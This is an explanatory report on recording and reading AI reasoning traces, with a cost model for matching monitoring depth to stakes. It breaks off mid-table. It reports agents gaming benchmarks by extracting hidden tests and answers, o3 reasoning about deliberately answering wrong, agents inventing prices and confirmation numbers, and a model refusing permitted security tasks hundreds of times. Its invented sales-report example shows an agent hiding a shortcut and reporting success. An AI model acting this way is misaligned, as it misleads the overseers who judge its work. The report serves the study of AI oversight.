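# When to record and read an AI model's reasoning in full: stakes, evidence and cost

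## What a reasoning trace is and how it can be inspected

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers a question or takes an action. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length, and users can no longer turn it off on several of the strongest models of 2026. The trace is mostly in ordinary language, so people and other programs can read it, and it sometimes contains a plan or a doubt that the answer leaves out. Developers and evaluators therefore have to decide how much of this text to keep, who or what should read it, and how closely. Some would read all of it, and others would read more closely when a failure could do more harm.

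### How a model produces a trace

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text before it. A reasoning model begins its output with working notes. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model uses these notes to restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and drop the paths that fail. OpenAI says its own models generate between a few hundred and tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response.

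Much of the interest in traces concerns agents, which are models that pursue a goal in a loop using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a file editor. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's run into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, any standing instructions to the model, and the settings of the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. During execution, the model reasons, calls a tool, receives the result or an error message, and reasons again. The loop can run for a few steps or for thousands, and it stops when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The outputs are the final submission and, in a test, the grade.

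Here is a short invented run, in which a company has an agent repair a sales report.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The nightly sales report has stopped working. Find the cause and repair it. Do not change the customer database. |
| Reasoning | The error log should show where it stops. |
| Tool call | Open report.log |
| Tool output | Line 212: customer 4471 has no country. Report stopped. |
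| Reasoning | I can't fill in the country, the database is off limits. If the script skips customers without a country, the report will finish. The totals will be too low, but probably nobody will check. |
| Tool call | Edit report.py to skip customers without a country, then run it |
| Tool output | Report finished. 9,310 customers included. |
| Final answer | I have repaired the report. It now runs to the end. |

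The whole table is the transcript, and the two reasoning rows are the trace. Without those rows, the table is an action record, which contains only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. A raw trace is the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it. Many providers instead show customers a summarised trace, which is a shortened version of that reasoning.

### Why traces became a safety tool

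Around 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when a prompt told them to think out loud. This text was weak evidence about the model, because training had pushed it, like the rest of the model's output, towards looking helpful and harmless. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and elsewhere, argued that this had changed with reasoning models. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a highly scored final answer. If the score doesn't depend on the trace, training puts little pressure on the model to make the trace look good, so the trace may show things that training has removed from the answers. Models that exploited flaws in their training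 tasks had often first written phrases like "Let's hack" in their traces.

The paper gives two reasons why this might work. The stronger, necessity, is that models have to write out some of their reasoning. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information about a token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers and can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the text the model writes. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore go through the trace, which serves as working memory. Severe harms such as sabotage that avoids detection probably require long planning of this kind. The weaker reason, propensity, is that models tend to think out loud on easier tasks too, although nothing forces them to. This is useful to a monitor but not guaranteed. The paper concedes that necessity also has gaps, since some of the relevant reasoning may never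 be written down and some dangerous actions take little thought.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because heavier reinforcement learning might let traces drift away from readable language, training on the content of traces might teach models to write reassuring ones, and new architectures might reason without words. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell, from actions, outputs and other available evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry association, addressed the subject in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). By late 2026 there was some evidence for the worry. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill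 and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expected traces to become less useful to monitors as models improve. A separate doubt concerns faithfulness, or how far a trace reflects what produced the answer or action.

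### Capture, retention and analysis

An organisation deciding how much to monitor can make three separate decisions: what to capture, how long to keep it, and how much of it to analyse.

Capture means storing a trace, whether or not anyone reads it. This has to be decided before the run, because a model given the same instructions again will usually write a different trace, so rerunning it is unlikely to recover one that wasn't stored. Capture also extends to what the agent was told and how its work was graded. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions often come partly from the test, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so reconstructing what the agent saw can take real work. They want the log to include the grader's rubric and decision as well. Customers of a model's developer may be able to store a complete trace but not read it. Anthropic returns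 an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer passes back so that the model can continue where it left off, and OpenAI has a similar arrangement for customers who do not want their data stored.

How long a company keeps traces determines how far back an investigator can look when a problem is discovered late, but longer retention also keeps private or sensitive material in storage for longer. Analysis can happen later if the traces are kept, and it can cover only some of them. A company might capture every trace, delete each one after ninety days, run a monitor over one in ten and show people only what the monitor flags. An outsider told only that this company "keeps everything" would learn very little about its oversight. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, therefore recommends that companies publish the fraction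 of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment.

### Levels of inspection

The shallowest way to inspect a run is to check only its result. The invented run ends with a finished report, so an automatic test would pass it. Most benchmarks for agents work this way, according to Kirgis and colleagues. They illustrate the drawback with two coding agents that get the same score for failing a task, though one made a small syntax error and the other deleted an entire branch of the project.

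The action record shows the edit that skips customers without a country, and a reader who knows the business may realise that the totals will be too low. The record doesn't show whether the agent overlooked this or accepted it, and a summarised trace may not either. "Found a customer without a country and changed the script to skip such records" would be an accurate summary of the example, but it omits the remark about nobody checking. Anthropic uses a different model from the one that did the reasoning to write its summaries, and says they preserve the key ideas. Many of its current models return no thinking text unless the customer asks for it.

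At the next level, software reads the raw trace. A scanner is an automated check that looks for a defined pattern in transcripts, and it can be as simple as a word search. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) searched transcripts of hacking exercises for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find out whether refusals were lowering models' scores. The search found a few cases but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. They then gave a language model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal, and had it read whole transcripts. Its choices matched a researcher's labels on 99% of 400 samples. Refusal is fairly clear-cut, though, and subtler behaviour is harder to define in a rubric.

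A monitor is an AI model that reads another model's actions, reasoning or both and flags what looks wrong. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning text, alongside ordinary security and network monitoring.

The last level is close reading of raw traces by people, which is slow. In the hacking exercises, 40 tasks with ten attempts each made 400 runs of up to 2.5 million tokens, so one evaluation could use up to a billion tokens, which is more than anyone reads. Dubois and colleagues advise sampling some runs at random and choosing others where trouble is likely, such as runs that barely passed, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, or rare but important categories. To examine a particular moment, they suggest that the five turns on either side are often more helpful than the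 entire transcript. In practice, the last two levels are combined, with software choosing what people read. Deep inspection means close analysis of raw traces by a capable model, a person or the two together.

### Error rates and timing

Suppose an evaluator has 1,100 runs, 100 known to be bad and 1,000 known to be innocent. A monitor flags 80 of the bad runs and 50 of the innocent ones. Its catch rate, the share of bad runs it flags, is 80%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent runs it flags, is 5%. About 62% of the 130 flagged runs are bad, which makes reading them all worthwhile. But bad runs are usually much rarer. If the same 100 bad runs were among 100,000 innocent ones, a monitor with the same rates would flag 5,080 runs, and fewer than 2% of those would be bad.

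Setting the monitor to flag on weaker suspicion raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the response is simply to have the agent try again, which uses few resources.

Measuring a catch rate requires a set of runs known to be bad, and in ordinary use nobody has the full list. Dubois and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the runs that a scanner did not flag, to see what it misses. OpenAI and Anthropic also construct transcripts containing harmful actions, called synthetic attacks, and count how many their monitors flag. GovAI objects that Anthropic's published figure is measured too early in the process, because later filters can discard a flagged transcript before any human reviewer sees it. If filters dropped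 30 of the 80 bad runs flagged in the example above, the monitor's catch rate would still be 80%, but only 50% of the bad runs would reach a reviewer.

What an overseer can do about a flagged action depends on when it is reviewed. Real-time monitoring reviews an action before it takes effect, so the overseer can block it, substitute a safer one or call in a person. The review has to be quick and can use only the run so far, and every false alarm delays work. Offline monitoring reviews actions after the agent has carried them out, which allows more time and use of the whole transcript. That would be good enough for the sales report, since someone can correct the script and run it again the next morning, but it may be too late to reverse a payment or recover a deleted database. Offline review can also happen anywhere from minutes to months after the action, which is presumably why GovAI wants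 companies to report the lag between an attack and its detection.

### Where the question arises

Companies, outside evaluators and governments already run monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, itself an independent evaluator. What these groups need from monitors depends on the stakes, meaning how much harm a failure could do given the system's access, autonomy and scale and how reversible its actions are.

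In capability and safety evaluations, the usual danger is a wrong conclusion about what a model can do or is inclined to do, and a score can mislead testers in either direction. Korbak and colleagues say that reviewing traces has helped developers notice broken tools, memorised answers and models that recognise a test.

Many evaluations run in a sandbox, a computing environment where an agent can run code without reaching outside systems. The stakes are low while the agent stays contained, but testers sometimes give it outside access on purpose. In a test of hacking skills, UK AISI gave agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the task. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring of evaluations, according to its paper *Building a more secure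 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Agents used inside AI companies help with safety research and with training new models, so a misaligned one could interfere with the work meant to expose it. AI monitors review the agents' transcripts, and people look at what the monitors flag. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside the companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models.

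Public deployment has the most runs and the widest range of stakes, from recipe questions to agents working in finance or critical national infrastructure. The traces may contain users' private information, and failures affect people outside the company. An organisation that deploys an agent often can't read its reasoning. Unless it runs an open model on its own machines, it generally has only the action record and perhaps a summary, while the provider keeps the readable trace.

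## The case for reading full transcripts in evaluations

Benchmark scores guide decisions about releasing, funding and deploying agents, so a wrong score can do damage well beyond the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe a chain of three inferences from score to decision: that the score reflects a real capability, that the capability carries over to real use, and that the agent exercises it without doing harm. A pass or fail alone can't confirm any of these. They therefore hold that evaluators must study transcripts, which they call logs, before anyone relies on a score, though they don't claim that this alone makes a score trustworthy. They read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks and compared the failures they found with those that METR, UK AISI and other testers had reported.

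### When a score misstates capability

An agent can pass a test without the skill it is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues cite web-browsing agents that were supposed to research factual questions but instead found the benchmark's answers in a public repository and copied them.

METR (2026) encountered the problem on a larger scale when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate therefore depended on how METR treated these runs.

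| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard them | About 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If it had checked only whether each run passed, it would have had the last figure and no others to compare it with.

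Detected cheating is usually rarer than this. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on a search of the centre's old transcripts. They found that at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs succeeded through cheating, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. The highest share came from a security test in which agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the flaw they were assigned.

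In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found much higher rates on some of them, including evidence of shortcuts in 67% of runs on a science benchmark. They called a score misleading only if they had evidence that the test left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. A score would not count as misleading if the agent opened a file of hidden answers and then ignored it. In one case that did count, the agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list in order. It submitted a published design with 60 comparisons and received full marks, but its transcript showed no search for a design. The submission alone could not have shown whether the agent had worked out the design or reproduced it. Where the researchers could compare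 scores on the same task with and without the shortcut, the shortcut had added between 0.45 and 1.00 to the score, and full marks in the sorting task were 1.00.

Checking how a model reached its answers sometimes barely changes its score. Anthropic reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems, the model still got eight of them right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

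Scores can also be too low. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied at random, so nobody could have reproduced them exactly. After those faults were fixed and the scaffold was made less restrictive, the model scored 95%. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has examined the test in detail and read some transcripts.

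### UK AISI's review of 6,390 runs

Refusals can lower a score too, as UK AISI found in 2025 when it reviewed its own security tests. It had run nine models from two developers, identified only by letters and numbers, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text. Each model attempted each task ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs. Newer models had higher headline scores, and the newest from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

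The reviewers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a fault in the test. They then counted the messages and tool calls in all the transcripts, and finally used word searches and AI scanners to look for particular behaviours. The scanners read one message at a time, which was more reliable than giving them a whole transcript.

The worst problem showed up in the length of the transcripts. About 30% of the runs by one model, B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in those runs were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted these refusals as answers, calling the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Because B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether the model was able to solve those tasks. Mistaking refusal for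 inability is a serious error in a test of dangerous skills, since a later version of the model or a different prompt might not produce the refusals.

Other models gave up more gradually. In 20% to 60% of their messages on the ten unsolved tasks that AISI scanned, three models claimed that the task was impossible with the information provided, asked for more information, or gave the user instructions. One model, unable to get a program it needed, gave up in a message that began "My dearest friend". The review also found a fault in the set-up. AISI had set reasoning to "high" for every reasoning model, but two of them hardly reasoned.

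A shorter account, UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, adds that two agents called a tool on fewer than half their turns, although they were instructed to call one every time. AISI established that B4's score did not measure B4's ability, but not how much higher the scores should have been. It did not rerun the tests with the refusals and tool problems fixed, and it checked the scanners' output only by sampling.

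### From the benchmark to real use

Even an accurate score may not predict how useful an agent will be. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, marks a code change as correct if it passes automatic tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for tasks from this benchmark and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without being told who or what had written them. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

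METR warns against treating this as a limit on what the agents can do, because a human developer would normally get feedback and revise. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result does show, as Kirgis and colleagues argue, that benchmarks miss qualities that matter in practice, but the maintainers found the problems by reading finished code, without needing the transcripts.

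Kirgis and colleagues make better use of transcripts in their own study of airline customer service. In τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra, an agent runs a help desk. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. They examined 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the benchmark's 50 tasks, and scored each model by the share of tasks it succeeded at in all five attempts. This is a demanding measure, since an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt would get all five right only about 24% of the time.

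The researchers began with tasks that looked suspicious, either because agents succeeded less than 5% of the time or because stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. From these they developed a rubric for distinguishing an agent's mistake from a fault in the task. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, applied the rubric to failed runs with access to the policy and the official answer, and the researchers then checked every task themselves. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbade. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

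Removing those 25 tasks raised the models' average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. These averages imply that the models scored only about 1.6% on the removed tasks, and a very low success rate was one of the signs that had led the researchers to look for errors. Removing any 25 tasks that nearly every agent failed would have raised the average by about as much, so the increase is evidence of hidden capability only if the removed tasks were faulty.

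Some independent evidence supports this. Researchers at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, and 20 of them were among the 25. The AI judges were less discriminating. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 but also nine sound ones. Relying on either judge alone would have meant discarding good tasks along with the bad.

In the second part of the study, Kirgis and colleagues tested how the agents handled customers who pushed for exceptions. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy did not allow. An AI judge looked for runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. The judge counted a run only if the customer had pressed the agent to break a clear rule and the agent did so to satisfy the customer. The researchers called the share of runs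 without such a lapse "persuasion resistance".

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing by score would have had no reason to prefer either. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers are too few to predict how often an agent would give in to real ones, but a gap of that size is a good reason to test further before deploying either model to the public.

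### Misconduct behind a correct result

An agent can also reach the right result by improper means. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-Bench's airline and retail tasks. For each run, a GPT-5 judge checked whether the agent had broken the policy, misstated it, invented data, claimed to have done something it had not, misread the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered. Depending on the model and setting, 27% to 78% of the successful runs had at least one of these faults. Mistral's agent, for example, made up prices and confirmation numbers.

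Leaving out the tainted successes changed the order of the models. In retail, Mistral had beaten Kimi by 68% to 61%, but Kimi led by 27% to 16% when only clean successes counted. The researchers read all 131 tainted airline successes and agreed with the judge on about 94% of them. The figures somewhat overstate the danger, because a wrong statement about a fee counts as much as a forbidden refund. Some of the airline cases may also reflect errors in the benchmark, since Kirgis and colleagues found nine tasks in which the official answer itself broke the policy. Still, they cite similar results for web agents, which violated policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully.

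### What only the reasoning showed

The example that depends most on the trace comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model considered underperforming on a capability test, then answered honestly. Its action record would look the same as that of a model that had never considered underperforming, and a perfect grader would give both full marks based on actions alone.

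The score from that run is accurate, so the concern is about other runs. In another example from the same research, o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty and that it "should intentionally answer incorrectly". To an evaluator who sees only the answers, a deliberate mistake looks like ignorance. An evaluator who had read about the idea of deliberate failure in an honest run's transcript would have reason to recheck o3's low scores elsewhere. But one such passage doesn't prove a settled tendency, since a model may write down an option that it would never choose.

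Most of the other findings did not depend on the models' reasoning. In the airline study, the researchers found the faults in the tasks by comparing the policy, the database, the official answers and the agents' actions. The persuasion measure used the customer's messages and the agent's replies and tool calls. UK AISI did not scan the models' reasoning in its review of 6,390 runs, and B4's refusals were clear from its messages and submissions. Cao and colleagues also worked from conversations and actions. They acknowledge that this cannot reveal when an agent gets the right result through faulty reasoning, and suggest recording traces to catch such cases.

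UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) gives a more direct comparison. An AI monitor read the models' actions and any available reasoning, and found that every model tested had tried to cheat in some runs. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, although AISI did not have full access to that model's reasoning. Where AISI had full access, the trace often didn't mention the cheating. Some traces included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then went ahead in some of those runs and refrained in others. Only the trace could distinguish a run in which the model considered the question and refrained from one in which the question never arose.

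There is strong evidence for reading what agents did in evaluations, but the argument for reading their reasoning is narrower. The reasoning matters most when a model's behaviour doesn't show its intentions, or when the model might have failed deliberately.

### Two objections

Many of these problems began with a faulty test. Kirgis and colleagues accept in principle that evaluators should build better benchmarks, but they argue that as tasks become longer and more open-ended, even careful designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will find.

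The recent history of coding benchmarks supports the case for reading full transcripts. After finding serious faults in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI advised others to move to SWE-Bench Pro, which had longer and more realistic tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's later audit of that benchmark. An automated check of the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of these, and a separate group of software engineers judged 249 to be broken. Some tests demanded details that the instructions never mentioned, and others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best models had by then reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken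 tasks.

The objection still has some force. Someone who compared the airline's policy with the official answers could have found several of the faulty tasks without running an agent, and a task needs repairing only once. OpenAI hopes that benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers will have fewer faults. But a stronger model may find a shortcut in a task that was sound for last year's models, which is a reason to review transcripts again with each new model. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends checking them for basic faults in tools and tasks as well as for cheating. Having people do all the reading would be too expensive, but AI reviewers can do some of it. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving them a rubric of known cheating methods for each benchmark, with an extra category for anything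 new.

Others object that only outcomes matter. They argue that an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has shown ability, and that evaluators should not prescribe the method. Anthropic similarly recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers missed. On a successor to τ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the official answer, but the benchmark scored this as a failure.

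Kirgis and colleagues answer that this confuses evaluation with deployment. A benchmark is meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and an agent that succeeds on it may fail with a different scaffold or in a different environment. An agent that copied its answers from a public repository can't do the same when a customer gives it a new problem. This is compatible with Anthropic's advice, since an evaluator can give full marks for an unexpected solution and still read the transcript to judge whether the agent would succeed elsewhere.

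Kirgis and colleagues' reply is less effective against someone who counts everything the agent did to the world as an outcome, including improper refunds, invented prices and broken code. That person already has reason to examine the action record closely, and disagrees with them mainly about the reasoning.

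## The case for matching the depth of inspection to the stakes

An organisation doesn't have to inspect all its agents equally closely. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications, and recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are high. At present, they say, companies choose what to monitor according to their engineering budgets rather than the stakes. People who take this view accept that reasoning can reveal things that actions don't, but they doubt that inspecting it is worth the expense in every run.

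UK AISI's primer of December 2026 states that an agent's potential harm grows with its access and with the stakes of its setting and task. Its examples of high-stakes settings are critical national infrastructure, AI safety research and financial services. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people can't approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions, so it recommends placing human decisions at points chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action.

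### What makes the stakes high

Severity is the damage one failure would do. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts an agent as high-stakes if it can see sensitive personal or financial data, create legal liability through what it writes, affect someone's health or alter critical code. Its low-stakes examples include scheduling and summarising.

Reversibility is how easily someone can undo the damage. Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. The sales agent in the earlier example made a change that anyone could undo in a minute, but the totals would stay too low until somebody noticed. *AI and Human Oversight*, a 2025 proposal for grading AI systems by risk, is therefore right to count the chance of detecting an error before it does harm as part of a decision's consequences, along with the severity and probability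 of harm.

Access determines what an agent can damage. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox from those that can reach a company's internal systems or outside services. It also distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. An agent that can only read a customer database can't corrupt it, though it might still leak what it reads. Agents that use a computer and browser as a person would are harder to classify, because no fixed list of tools limits what they can do.

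Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does without a person. At one end of IMDA's scale, a person approves every action. Further along, people approve only significant steps, such as writing to a database, and then only critical ones, such as deleting it. At the far end, they observe or audit the work afterwards. More autonomy leaves people fewer chances to stop a mistake. Autonomy alone doesn't make an agent dangerous, since a fully autonomous agent in a sealed sandbox can do little harm.

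Scale covers both how far one failure spreads and how often the agent runs. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading agents that a company builds for its own use, measures the spread as "blast radius", from a single user or small scope at the lowest level to the whole company or the public at the highest.

How much checking an evaluation needs also depends on the decision that rests on it. *AI and Human Oversight* bases the level of oversight on how much an AI system influences a decision and how serious that decision is, and the same two factors apply to a test result. A score that is one of a dozen figures on an internal dashboard needs less checking than a score used to approve a model for release.

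Adding up scores for these components can mislead. An irreversible transfer of $10 million isn't safe just because five components score low, and a task that sounds frightening poses little risk if the agent has no means of carrying it out.

### When deeper inspection pays

The components can guide a decision more precisely if they feed into a comparison of costs and losses. Let p be the chance that a run fails seriously. The inspection already in place catches a share d₀ of serious failures, and a deeper one would catch a larger share, d₁. If each catch prevents a loss of H, the present inspection saves p × d₀ × H per run on average, and the deeper one saves p × d₁ × H. The gain from going deeper is the difference between the two. Writing Δd for d₁ − d₀, and c for the added cost per run, deeper inspection pays when

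**p × Δd × H > c**

Severity, scale and reversibility mostly affect H. Access and autonomy affect both H and p, because an agent with more tools and less supervision has more ways to go wrong. The cost c includes computing, the time people spend on false alarms, and any delay to the agent's work.

H is the loss that a catch still prevents, which may be less than the whole damage. If a monitor blocks a mistaken payment of $20,000, H is $20,000. If it flags the payment a day later and the bank can recover half, H is $10,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends putting human checkpoints where there is evidence that stepping in can still change the outcome.

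Versions of this comparison already exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, includes a definition of risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which is roughly p × H. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares expected harm with the cost of review and, in its simplest case, recommends reviewing every action if the harm is greater and none otherwise. That case assumes that review prevents all the harm. If deeper reading adds only 28 percentage points to the catch rate, the expected harm has to be about 3.6 times the cost of the reading to justify it. METR similarly suggests using measurements of monitors to inform how much monitoring an agent needs and what kind.

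A company with a fixed budget may not be able to afford every inspection that would be worth the cost. It should then spend first where p × Δd × H is largest for each dollar of c. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) reasons similarly that a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module has less time for a fragile one. If the existing monitor on the most important agent already catches nearly everything, the next hour of review may be more useful on another agent.

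### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a company's agent fails seriously once in 10,000 runs. An AI monitor can read a run's actions for $0.10 and its trace for another $0.20. It wrongly flags 5% of innocent runs, and each false alarm takes $20 of someone's time, which adds an average of $1.00 per run. When the monitor reads both actions and traces, it catches 80% of the bad runs, 28 percentage points more than with actions alone. Only the 80% and the 28 points are based on experiments, from METR's early work on monitoring.

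Suppose the company already monitors actions, and adding traces would leave the false-alarm rate at 5%. The company already pays for those false alarms, so c is only the $0.20 it costs to read the trace. The break-even value of H is 0.20 / (0.0001 × 0.28), or about $7,100. The company should read the traces if a catch would prevent a loss larger than that.

A company with no monitoring that started monitoring both actions and traces would catch the full 80% but pay the full $1.30. It would break even at 1.30 / (0.0001 × 0.80), which is $16,250. Monitoring actions alone would cost $1.10 and catch 52%, so it would break even only at about $21,150. On these figures, such a company should monitor both or neither, because false alarms cost the same either way and monitoring traces as well catches more.

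The chance of failure moves these thresholds a great deal.

| Chance of serious failure per run | Break-even H when adding traces to an action monitor | Break-even H when starting from no monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About $71 | About $163 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About $710 | $1,625 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About $7,100 | $16,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About $71,000 | $162,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About $710,000 | $1,625,000 |

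If each catch prevents a $20,000 loss, the company should add traces at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 100,000.

False alarms matter nearly as much. They make up about three quarters of the $1.30, and cutting them from 5% to 1% of runs would lower the break-even from $16,250 to $6,250 for a company starting from nothing. If adding traces raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the extra cost would double to $0.40 per run, and the $7,100 threshold would double too.

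The benefit of reading traces can also change. If the weakening that Taylor and colleagues reported cut the gain from traces from 28 points to 14, the threshold would again double. A better simple check would also reduce the gain. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors that use only simple measurements of each step and take microseconds to run. On 2,823 agent runs, they caught 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. The failures included loops, chains of tool errors and made-up results, so the figure may not apply to an agent that is hiding something. But an organisation worried mainly about ordinary breakdowns has good reason to try the simple check before paying for a monitor that reads everything.

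A quick check can save more money than a more thorough one that comes later. Suppose a company can check a $20,000 payment before it goes out by monitoring only the model's actions. If it also reads the reasoning trace, the check isn't done until the next day, when the bank can recover only half the money. The quick check catches 52% of bad payments and saves an average of $10,400 per bad payment, while the slower one catches 80% but saves only $8,000.

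In an evaluation, many runs support a single decision, so it makes more sense to apply the rule to the whole set. Inspecting 700 runs at $1.30 each would cost $910. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the headline result is seriously misleading, and inspection would reveal half of such errors, inspection is worthwhile when a wrong decision would cost more than $36,400. Releasing a model because of a mistaken safety result could easily cost more. A developer might therefore read every trace in a release evaluation but only a few from the same model in everyday use.

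### Low, medium and high stakes

Most organisations won't calculate a threshold for every agent, and a few tiers are easier to manage. For critical uses such as clinical AI and infrastructure control, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) recommends formal safety analysis and independent attempts to make the system fail, while moderate uses rely on standard tests and automated monitoring. The table below extends these tiers to reasoning traces and is this report's own synthesis, not a published standard.

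| Stakes | Examples | Capture | Automated reading | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Summarising meeting notes; practice tasks in a sealed sandbox | Full transcripts where privacy and storage allow, with early deletion | Cheap scanners on all action records; a monitor on a small random sample of traces | Serious flags, plus a few random runs after a change of model or tools |
| Medium | Updating customer records that a backup can restore; a benchmark used to choose between products | Full transcripts, kept for longer than errors usually take to surface | A monitor on all action records, on the traces of flagged runs and on a random sample of other traces | Flagged runs and a regular sample of unflagged ones |
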